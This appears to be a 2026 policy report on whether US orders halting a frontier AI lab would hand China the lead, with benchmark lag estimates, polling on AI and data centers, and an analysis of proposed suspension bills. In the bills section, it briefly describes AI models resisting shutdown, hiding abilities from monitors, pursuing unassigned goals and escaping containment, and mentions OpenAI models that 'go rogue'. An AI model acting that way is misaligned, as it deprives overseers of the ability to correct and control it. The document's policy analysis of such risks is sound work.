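President Trump cited the lead over China when he refused to sign a voluntary testing order in May 2026, and again when he rejected a slowdown in September. People who make this argument say that the United States has a small lead in a technology likely to decide which country is richer and better armed, that China will keep going if American labs stop, and that the lost months will be hard to win back. They have some evidence. Beijing's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering," according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote a 2026 report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI," according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

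Whether a halt order would help China depends on how far Chinese models lag, how close the other US labs are to the halted one, how long the halt lasts, and whether it stops release, internal use or training. Based on late-2026 figures, halting one lab for a few weeks would barely reduce the US lead, while halting every US lab for most of a year could eliminate it.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

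The most recent estimate puts the best open-weight model about three months behind proprietary models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each major open-weight model, he found the first public proprietary model with at least the same score and counted the days between them. On December 3, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

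That number depends partly on the date of measurement. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Measured to October 23, when Moonshot launched the model, it would be 52 days. Raschka also warns that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to an Epoch AI analysis, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, scored 157.3 on the index when it came out in July 2026, a little over four months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed that level in March. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K3 is about five points wide, so the true lag could be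 three to seven months.

CAISI (2026) found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, in April and put it about eight months behind. It treated each model as a student taking an exam. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, so DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving.

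The tests DeepSeek chose put its model only two months behind. CAISI included private tests, and developers cannot easily train a model to do well on questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar difference across 17 tests, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American technology, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. The bigger problem is that its estimate is for a model from April.

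The gap also closes and reopens with each release. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reported that in October Artificial Analysis expected Kimi K3.1 Pro to cut the open models' deficit on its separate Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that by early December the same model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. An official who read only the October figure would have underestimated the American lead in December.

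| Measurement | Chinese model | Lag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Leaves out private models; changes daily |
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11–12 index points | Points do not convert into time; the tests change between versions |
| Epoch AI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | About 4 months | Margin of error is as large as the lag |
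| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Oldest model of the four |

A lag of three to eight months seems a fair summary. It may be longer in hacking, the ability that worried officials in June. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could already be dangerous to a poorly defended company.

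### A worked example

Epoch's newsletter of November 11 reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2, up from the previous record of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On November 17, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or one point about every 26 days.

Suppose the government stops Anthropic from training for a time T, and the next US lab is a time g behind. While Anthropic stands still, its rival catches up and then moves the frontier forward itself. Compared with where it would otherwise have been, the US frontier therefore slips by

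min(T, g),

the shorter of the two. If a rival is level, g is zero and the country loses nothing, however long the halt lasts. If the rival is four months behind, an 18-day halt costs 18 days and a two-year halt costs four months.

An order to withdraw a released model immediately leaves customers with the next-best model. They get the better one back when the order ends, and the lab can keep training in the meantime.

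| What the order stops | Loss to the US frontier | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 only, with GPT-6.2 Astra still on sale | About 0 points | None |
| Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, leaving GPT-6 Astra | 5 points | About 4 months |
| Training at every US lab for 18 days | 0.7 points | 18 days |
| Training at every US lab for a year | 14 points | 1 year |

The highest Chinese score in Epoch's data up to mid-August was Kimi K3's 157.3, nearly 17 points below Fable 5.2. That gap overstates the US lead because Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer and better. With scores rising 14 points a year, a lag of three to eight months implies a score of roughly 165 to 170 for the best Chinese model today. This crude guess suggests that withdrawing both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra could leave Chinese customers with a model about as good as the best one OpenAI and Anthropic still sold, while withdrawing only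 one of them would not.

The June 2026 order cut the lead of publicly available US models over the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, from 8.9 points to 8.1, a change much smaller than the error in the scores. Fable 5 scored 162.5 when Anthropic took it offline. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which stayed on sale, scored 161.7, and Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.6.

### Could one order slow every lab?

An order against one lab may frighten other labs into releasing less, or investors into funding less research. The formula above would then understate the loss, because it assumes that the other labs keep their usual pace.

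The June order also affected OpenAI, which held back GPT-5.6 for about two weeks at the government's request. In Epoch's data, no model released from then until mid-August beat Fable 5's score, but gaps of that length between records are normal. OpenAI's o1 held the record for more than three months from December 2024, when no halt was in effect.

Any chilling effect from the order was gone by the autumn. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic and Google followed with major models within weeks. Fable 5.2's score in November was about six points above Epoch's trend line. Investor confidence had also recovered. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion shortly before the order and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, according to *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny* (Linford,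 2026).

This is good evidence about a short order that the government quickly withdrew. It is much weaker evidence about a six-month halt, or about a government that issued several orders a year. Investors in June could reasonably expect Anthropic's models to return before its next fundraising.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Leading labs now use their models to build better ones. According to Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, evaluators said in November that Anthropic's pace had doubled. If progress speeds up, each lost day matters more. In the blog post *On Kimi K3*, thezvi put Kimi K3 about six months behind and made the same point about China's shrinking lag: "the months are denser now."

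If the whole frontier advanced at 28 points a year instead of 14, an 18-day halt at every lab would mean 1.4 points of lost progress instead of 0.7. China's lag would also equal twice as many points, so the halt would use up the same fraction of the lead.

The more serious worry is that the first lab to fully automate its research might gain a permanent lead. In that case, an 18-day delay could decide which lab wins, but only if the runner-up was less than 18 days behind. Other US labs may be that close to the leader. The best Chinese lab probably isn't, unless it has kept a much stronger model private. A halt at one US lab would more likely change which American company automated its research first.

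An order that stops only public access barely affects a lab's own research. The June letter was a partial exception because it locked out foreign employees, some of whom presumably worked on Anthropic's next model. An official worried about China could avoid much of the damage by letting a lab's vetted staff keep their access.

### Military users

The armed forces could lose more than the index suggests if they have built their systems around one company's model. Singer points out that despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, companies like it are driving the government's adoption of advanced AI. A rival model with the same test scores may need new security approvals, different software and retrained staff before a military unit can rely on it.

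Trump gave the Pentagon six months to drop Anthropic, which suggests that officials thought an overnight switch would be harmful but that the military could eventually manage without Claude.

Export controls on a public model need not affect a copy the military already runs on its own systems. An order can also exempt government users, much as Commerce restored Mythos 5 to selected agencies before the public regained access to Fable. Dependence on one supplier is therefore a good reason to exempt government users and buy from several labs, but a weaker reason to leave a dangerous model on public sale.

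### Would customers turn to Chinese models?

In June, customers who lost Fable had little reason to choose a Chinese model for its quality. Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 was still available, and its Epoch score of 157.7 was four points above that of the best Chinese model at the time. A month later, Kimi K3 came close to matching it.

Price is a stronger attraction. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot was pricing Kimi well below its US rivals. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that an open model scored two points below Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index at 30% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software. List prices can also mislead, because some models use far more text per answer. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) found that Kimi K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 on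 a set of realistic office tasks and took nearly an hour per task.

Use of open models grew after June. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that Fireworks, an American company that runs such models for customers, handled more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. Not all of that traffic goes to Chinese models, but they dominate among open models. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), includes a timeline that lists four key open-weight releases between January and August 2026, all of them Chinese.

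The Republican chairs of two House committees reported on November 20 that start-ups and large American companies were adopting Chinese models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They said companies chose the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

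None of this shows how many customers left because of the June order. The trend began before it, and the low prices would have attracted companies anyway. But the order gave companies another reason to choose downloadable models, which Washington cannot switch off once a company has them. That reason is strongest for foreign customers, because the June letter singled them out.

China also gains less than one might expect when US customers switch to Chinese models. When an American company downloads Kimi and runs it on American servers, Moonshot may earn little and need not see the company's data. China does gain influence over the tools that programmers get used to, and perhaps a way to hide flaws in them. These advantages matter, but they build up over years, and a few weeks without one US model would add little to them.

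### Chips and copied answers

Turning off Fable would not give Chinese labs the computing power and money they most lack. 佘, who is sympathetic to these labs, describes them as short of both compared with their American rivals.

US chip policy probably affects the race much more than halting one lab. Chinese companies had been getting around import limits by renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply these companies with significant computing power. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. If they are right, the rule could slow Moonshot by about six months per release, roughly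 ten times the length of the June halt. But Moonshot has an interest in how Washington sees the rule, and enforcing it abroad will be hard.

Chinese labs may also depend on distillation, which means training their models on answers from American models. The Decoder suggested this as a possible reason why Kimi K3 does so much worse at hacking than on general tests, since a model trained this way can imitate another model's answers without acquiring all of its abilities. If Chinese progress relies heavily on distillation, withdrawing a US model would slow China too.

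The evidence that Chinese labs rely on distilling US models is mixed. They released few impressive models in the two months after US companies strengthened their defenses against copying, which is consistent with such reliance. But Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains to its own technical innovations. 佘 rightly argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which improved despite those defenses, proves that Chinese models do not depend entirely on copying, though distillation could still account for some of the gains.

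### Where a halted lab's computers and staff would go

A lab would keep its staff and data centers during a short halt. Anthropic kept both in June, and when OpenAI paused some of its training after the July break-in, it moved people to security and safety work. A lab under a training halt could also use its chips to serve more customers with older models.

A year-long halt would be different, because leading labs rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which would look for another customer if the lab could no longer pay. The obvious customers would be other US labs, since Chinese companies now need a license to rent that much computing power. If three labs had equal computing power and one closed, for example, each of the others could end up with 50% more. They would not progress 50% faster, because good ideas and skilled people are also scarce.

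Many of the halted lab's employees would look for work. California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and several leading labs are in or near San Francisco. Researchers would need months to learn a new company's systems, and some would start their own firms instead. China or another country might hire the foreign researchers, especially if the order had locked them out of their own work. The US government could try to keep them by making it easy to change employers without losing their visas.

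### Halting every lab

The loss is capped at g only if another US lab keeps training. If officials stopped training everywhere in the country, the American lead would shrink by a month for every month of the halt. With a lead of three to eight months, the US could halt for one month and stay ahead, but a year-long halt would probably put China ahead. Chinese labs might slow down without American models to learn from, but officials could not count on it.

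Halting one lab barely reduces the US lead over China when other US labs are equally capable. But if the danger comes from that capability, the other labs' models are dangerous too and the halt averts little harm, so both C and H in the official's rule are small. Halting every US lab could avert far more harm, but it could also end the US lead. Stopping a single lab makes the most sense when the fault is its own, such as broken safeguards, poor security or a model that behaves worse than its competitors.

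A halt of all US labs would be much less risky if China joined it. Leicht warns that if even one major developer refused to slow down, almost as much risk would remain as before, and some US companies might refuse as well as Chinese ones. Singer thinks China's position could change if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Each country would then need a way to check that the other had stopped, and he calls the science of verification "nascent."

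## Public support for slowing AI and how far it reaches officials

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and most would accept slower progress in exchange for safety. But an official who halted a leading lab could not count on voters' gratitude, because few voters rank AI among their main concerns and many use the products that the halt would shut off. Public anger has moved officials further on data centers, which people can see and blame for their electricity bills.

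### What Americans want developers to do

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, about two weeks after the heads of several leading labs called for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Majorities of both parties chose "too quickly," including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

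The overall figure was almost the same in February, when 63% chose "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew's figures include 16% who were not sure, so the comparison is rough. The June order against Anthropic, the July break-in at Hugging Face and the labs' own warnings all came between the two polls, but they don't seem to have changed many people's views on the pace of AI.

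Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, asked adults to choose among four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Seventy-three percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when respondents had to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The public's fears are therefore closer to the misuse that officials cited in June than to the kind of accident OpenAI had in July.

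Support for a full stop depends heavily on which other options a poll offers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe. That is about twice Quinnipiac's 30%, even though proving safety is a much stricter condition than evaluating it. The most likely reason is that Quinnipiac's respondents could choose a slowdown instead, and most people worried about AI will take the milder option when they can.

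Wording also affects how many people sound enthusiastic about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly recruited people. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 9% were more excited than concerned about AI, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 37% chose a middle answer. Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% chose good and 55% chose harm. The questions differ, but the negative share is nearly the same in both, so the middle answer seems to attract mostly people who would otherwise sound mildly positive.

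### A growing gap between the parties

At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points, compared with 22 points in AP-NORC's September poll. That same month, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

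Polling methods may explain some of this difference. YouGov's panel consists of volunteers, and Roser left such panels out of his comparison because they can give badly biased results. If the gap did widen, President Trump's September remarks calling the fears a hoax may have contributed. But they cannot fully explain the gap, because Pew's June survey had already found more concern among Democrats than Republicans, by 56% to 49%. A Republican official who ordered a halt might now get less credit from her own party's voters than she would have in the spring.

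### Adding China to the question

Critics of these polls can fairly object that slowing down sounds harmless until someone mentions the price. Several pollsters have named one.

| Poll | Price or alternative in the question | For caution | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Safety standards might slow AI development | 86% | 9% (opposed the standards) |
| Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project | Safety rules might slow AI development | 80% | 9% |
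| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules might give up the US lead to China | A majority | Not a majority |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Racing to gain a decisive advantage over China | 50% | 23% |

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports the Change Research figures, which come from 2,702 registered voters. TIME reported the AI Policy Institute's poll and noted that the institute advocates a more cautious path. Gallup's partner works mainly on technological competition with China, so if anything it leans the other way. Even so, Gallup found that 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats would keep the safety rules.

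Support for caution looks weaker when a poll question mentions China, but it still exceeds support for speed. It is unclear how much of the drop is due to China, because the cautious option in the 2024 poll was also unusually ambitious. It involved preventing any country from building a powerful AI system. To isolate the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of one sample the same question, with China in only one version.

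Answers to direct questions about China suggest that voters care less about the AI race than officials do. In June, 43% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, slightly under half gave that much importance to competing with China, while about eight in ten gave it to keeping AI under human control. Republicans cared more about the competition than Democrats did.

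In Pew's June survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although American models were ahead. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead (43% to 30%; Pew Research Center, 2026), but were also more in favor of slowing AI development.

The China argument probably reflects officials' own priorities more than pressure from voters. Ignoring it could still hurt a president politically, because someone who tells a pollster that safety matters more than the race may blame the president if China announces a dramatic breakthrough months later.

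### Opinion in other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In 34 of 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Gallup also found more fear for the future in wealthy countries with many daily users, a pattern it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). These countries differ from others in many ways, so the pattern doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid of it, but it does count against the common hope that people will stop worrying once they get used to the technology.

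A US president who wanted other governments to join a slowdown might find their voters less eager for one than American voters. But people can like a technology and still want strict safety rules for it, as most airline passengers presumably do.

### Few people vote on AI

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as an important issue, which leaves only about 2% who did both. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than others to prioritize AI.

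The title of Jain's piece may be too harsh, because people can care about a danger but doubt that their votes will affect it, or have more urgent concerns, such as paying the rent.

AI is becoming more important to voters. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, lets people pick several priorities for the president and Congress. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, found that 16% picked AI in September, up from 7% the previous December. But 60% picked inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 38% health care. If a halt hurt the stock market or raised prices, an official could lose more support on those issues than she gained on AI.

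Neither party has a secure enough advantage on AI to count on gaining politically from a halt. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The Democrats had a wider lead, 42% to 29%, among registered voters in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), but that poll recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it.

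That poll, published five weeks before the midterms, also found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, though such a preference is easy to hold when nothing else is at stake. The Democrats' victory in November is weak evidence that voters acted on this preference, because Quinnipiac had found the party ahead on all seven issues it asked about, from health care to corruption, and President Trump's approval rating was 34%. Hashim also doubted that AI as an issue had decided many votes in congressional races.

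### The people who would lose something

According to Boudreau, 55% of Americans use AI tools at least once a week, and 19% use them several times a day. Among people earning more than $100,000 a year, 67% use them weekly. Many people who want AI to slow down must therefore also rely on it. Those who rely on it most are disproportionately well off, and politicians usually listen more readily to well-off people. The labs and their investors are even better organized than these users.

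A rough calculation shows how an official could lose votes by doing something popular. Quinnipiac's poll suggests that about 770 of every 1,000 adults want AI companies to stop or slow down. If 6% of them voted for her at the next election because she ordered a halt, she would gain 46 votes. About 550 of the 1,000 use AI every week. If halting every lab took away their tools and one in ten of them voted against her because of it, she would lose 55 votes.

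If she halts a single lab and only a fifth of weekly users lose anything, she loses 11 votes instead of 55. She might also gain fewer than 46, since people who want AI in general to slow down may not care about one company's model. The shares of people who would change their votes are guesses, but it is fairly safe to say that a halt is much less likely to anger users if they can switch to something similar.

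During the June shutdown, customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models, though at least one customer sued. Public opinion of AI hardly changed between March, when 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and September, when 53% did. Neither figure measures what people thought of the order, and a shutdown of ChatGPT after years of daily use would try their patience far more.

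### Data centers

On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused permits for data centers that use 50 megawatts or more. Her one-year moratorium requires the state's Department of Public Service to study the environmental effects of such centers, according to Faegre Drinker. The legislature passed a tougher bill in June that would bar centers using 20 megawatts or more, but Hochul had not signed it by early August.

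Opposition to data centers is broad and unusually intense. In May, Jones (2026) reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that seven in ten Americans opposed one in their area, and 48% of all adults were strongly opposed. Four months later, UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found 65% opposed and 11% in favor. Republicans opposed construction by 52% to 18%, and even the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement opposed it by 42% to 25%. This opposition is also fairly new. Boudreau found that the share of Americans against a local data center rose from 32% in December to 58% in September.

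The usual politics of a halt are reversed for new data centers. The neighbors know they would be affected, and they can fill a town meeting. When a state refuses a permit for an unbuilt data center, nobody loses a service, and many of the people who would have benefited live elsewhere. In the official's rule, a (the share of the harm she answers for) is high because the harm is local, and b (her share of the cost) is low.

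But the moratorium is weak evidence that public fear of AI could make officials halt a model. Respondents to the UMass poll did mention distrust of AI and the industry, but they also objected to the use of land and natural resources and to higher utility bills, which companies can address. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums weakens if AI companies promise to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. Hochul seems to have left room for such a bargain, since her order also told the state's development agency to propose ways to maximize the data centers' benefits. The moratorium also doesn't prevent a lab from training its next model in another state, such as Texas.

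### Laws and promises on frontier models

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after its ban on releasing dangerous models was removed. Two months earlier, a Future of Life Institute survey had found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. That support wasn't enough to keep the ban in the bill, though it may have made it harder for her to veto the whole bill. California's SB 53 also became law without a provision for shutting down models.

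According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Politicians can satisfy such a general demand with a reporting rule or a voluntary agreement, because few voters will check whether the measure lets anyone stop a dangerous model.

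Public opinion may have influenced Trump's accord with the six AI companies. He signed it on September 29, five weeks before the midterms. At the time, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. No public evidence shows that the polls influenced him, and the labs' warnings had also put pressure on him. But the accord let him show voters that he was acting on AI safety without having to slow any company down.

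## Bills that would let Washington suspend a model

Officials who want to halt a frontier model now have to stretch a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. Four proposals from 2026 would give them specific authority to order a halt: two House bills, an unpublished Senate draft, and a draft that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress when Politico published it in October. The proposals differ in how easily an official could order a halt and how much of the blame that official would take. None had become law by early December.

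### The four proposals

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary judgment and last up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the secretary would have to give the lab notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The lab could then ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. To continue the halt, the secretary would have to set out the evidence in a written finding and issue a final order lasting 90 days. Each renewal would require a new finding.

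The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a large model to be able to shut it down. The Homeland Security secretary could order a shutdown only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include a model resisting a shutdown, hiding its abilities from its monitors or pursuing a goal nobody gave it, even if nobody is hurt.

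In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would also create a "duty of care." The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

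Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) specifies a judge in Washington, D.C.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
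|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security secretary | The government; details unsettled | A judge, at Commerce's request |
| Trigger | Present or impending risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An incident that has already happened | A model judged unsafe | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
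| What it can stop | Development, release, internal use | Running the model and access to it | Release | Release or use |
| Duration | 45 days, then 90 at a time | No limit | Not reported | Not reported |
| Burden of proof | On Commerce, which needs "adequate evidence" | Not stated | Not reported | On Commerce, with no deference from the court |
| Court review | D.C. district court, after a final order | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days | Federal court | Before any halt |
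| Maximum penalty | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison if willful | $20 million a day | Not reported | Not reported |

The fines are small for a leading lab, and Anthropic's executives would probably worry more about prison. If the company had defied an order for 18 days, the length of the June halt, it would have owed at most $180 million for a single continuing violation of the FRONTIER Act and $360 million under the Kill Switch Act.

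### Who takes the blame

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest labs hire a licensed outside evaluator with access to their records. An evaluator who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. Ignoring that warning would raise the official's share of the harm (*a*). Anthropic's draft also has a 72-hour rule, which starts when the evaluator completes an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

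In both texts, an evaluator can delay the warning by delaying its conclusion. Bank examiners similarly put off the write-downs that would have triggered prompt corrective action. An evaluator who wants a lab's business next year has a stronger motive to wait than those examiners had. The FRONTIER Act counters this by revoking the licenses of evaluators who wrongly pass dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act's automatic expiry makes a short halt easier to order, because the official can promise that it will end, but it makes a long halt harder. To stop a model for a year, the secretary would have to sign and defend a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. An order under the Kill Switch Act stays in force until somebody lifts it, which makes it more frightening to sign but means the official doesn't have to renew it.

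The FRONTIER Act also requires the secretary to send Congress a copy of each order within three days. This would deter halts based on a grudge, but it would do little about undue reluctance to order one, because the secretary need not report a decision to ignore an evaluator's warning. However, state attorneys general could sign up to receive evaluators' referrals, so the warning might not stay secret.

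The main political advantage of Anthropic's draft is that, like SB 1047, it would lower b by making a judge share responsibility for a halt. But an official who asked a court for an order and lost would anger the lab without halting anything, so she may ask only when she is nearly certain to win. Under the FRONTIER Act, she would first issue a provisional order on her own, and courts could review that order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it.

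### The case against the House bills

The FRONTIER Act barely sets up the office that would administer it. One line in the definitions requires the commerce secretary to appoint an under secretary for AI security, who then has 180 days to write rules for labs' safety plans and for licensing evaluators. The bill provides no budget or special hiring powers. An earlier draft would have given most of this work to CAISI and authorized $100 million a year for it. This is a serious weakness, because the office would need engineers to judge which warnings are sound.

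The secretary who issued an order would also run the hearing on it. Before making the finding needed for a final order, Commerce would have to apply any testing methods it had published. An administration that kept its methods secret, as the White House has done with its testing framework, would have less to prove to justify a final order.

The bill's sponsors can answer that final orders still go to a court and that the bill would stop officials from improvising. Its process would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

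Rep. Ted Lieu, who sponsored the Kill Switch Act with Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models," according to his office's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. The bill would give the government clear authority, but only after something has gone wrong, which could be too late if thieves had already copied the model. It does not mention stopping training, and it would work through CISA, the cybersecurity agency, which has lost much of its staff.

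### Anthropic's draft and its reply

In June Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, so the limits in its draft bill surprised many of its allies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Commerce can currently send a letter and argue its case later. Under the draft, it would have to convince a judge who did not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and who had to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public.

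Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. The draft names C from the official's rule but not H. A judge would hear about the danger anyway, since Commerce has to prove it, but a list that mentions only one side could still affect the ruling in a close case.

Under the draft, evaluators could also certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits. But Hashim said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on labs' security and models that escape containment.

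Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied in a post quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection from abuse, but that the bar could not be so high that officials never used it. He compared the court procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answered that workplace mistakes are usually reversible, and that even there a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards.

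After its year with the Trump administration, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved. An emergency order lasting a few days, followed by a quick hearing before an independent judge, would protect a lab almost as well as a hearing beforehand, and would not leave a dangerous model running while lawyers prepared their case.

### State laws

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would preempt, or override, state laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

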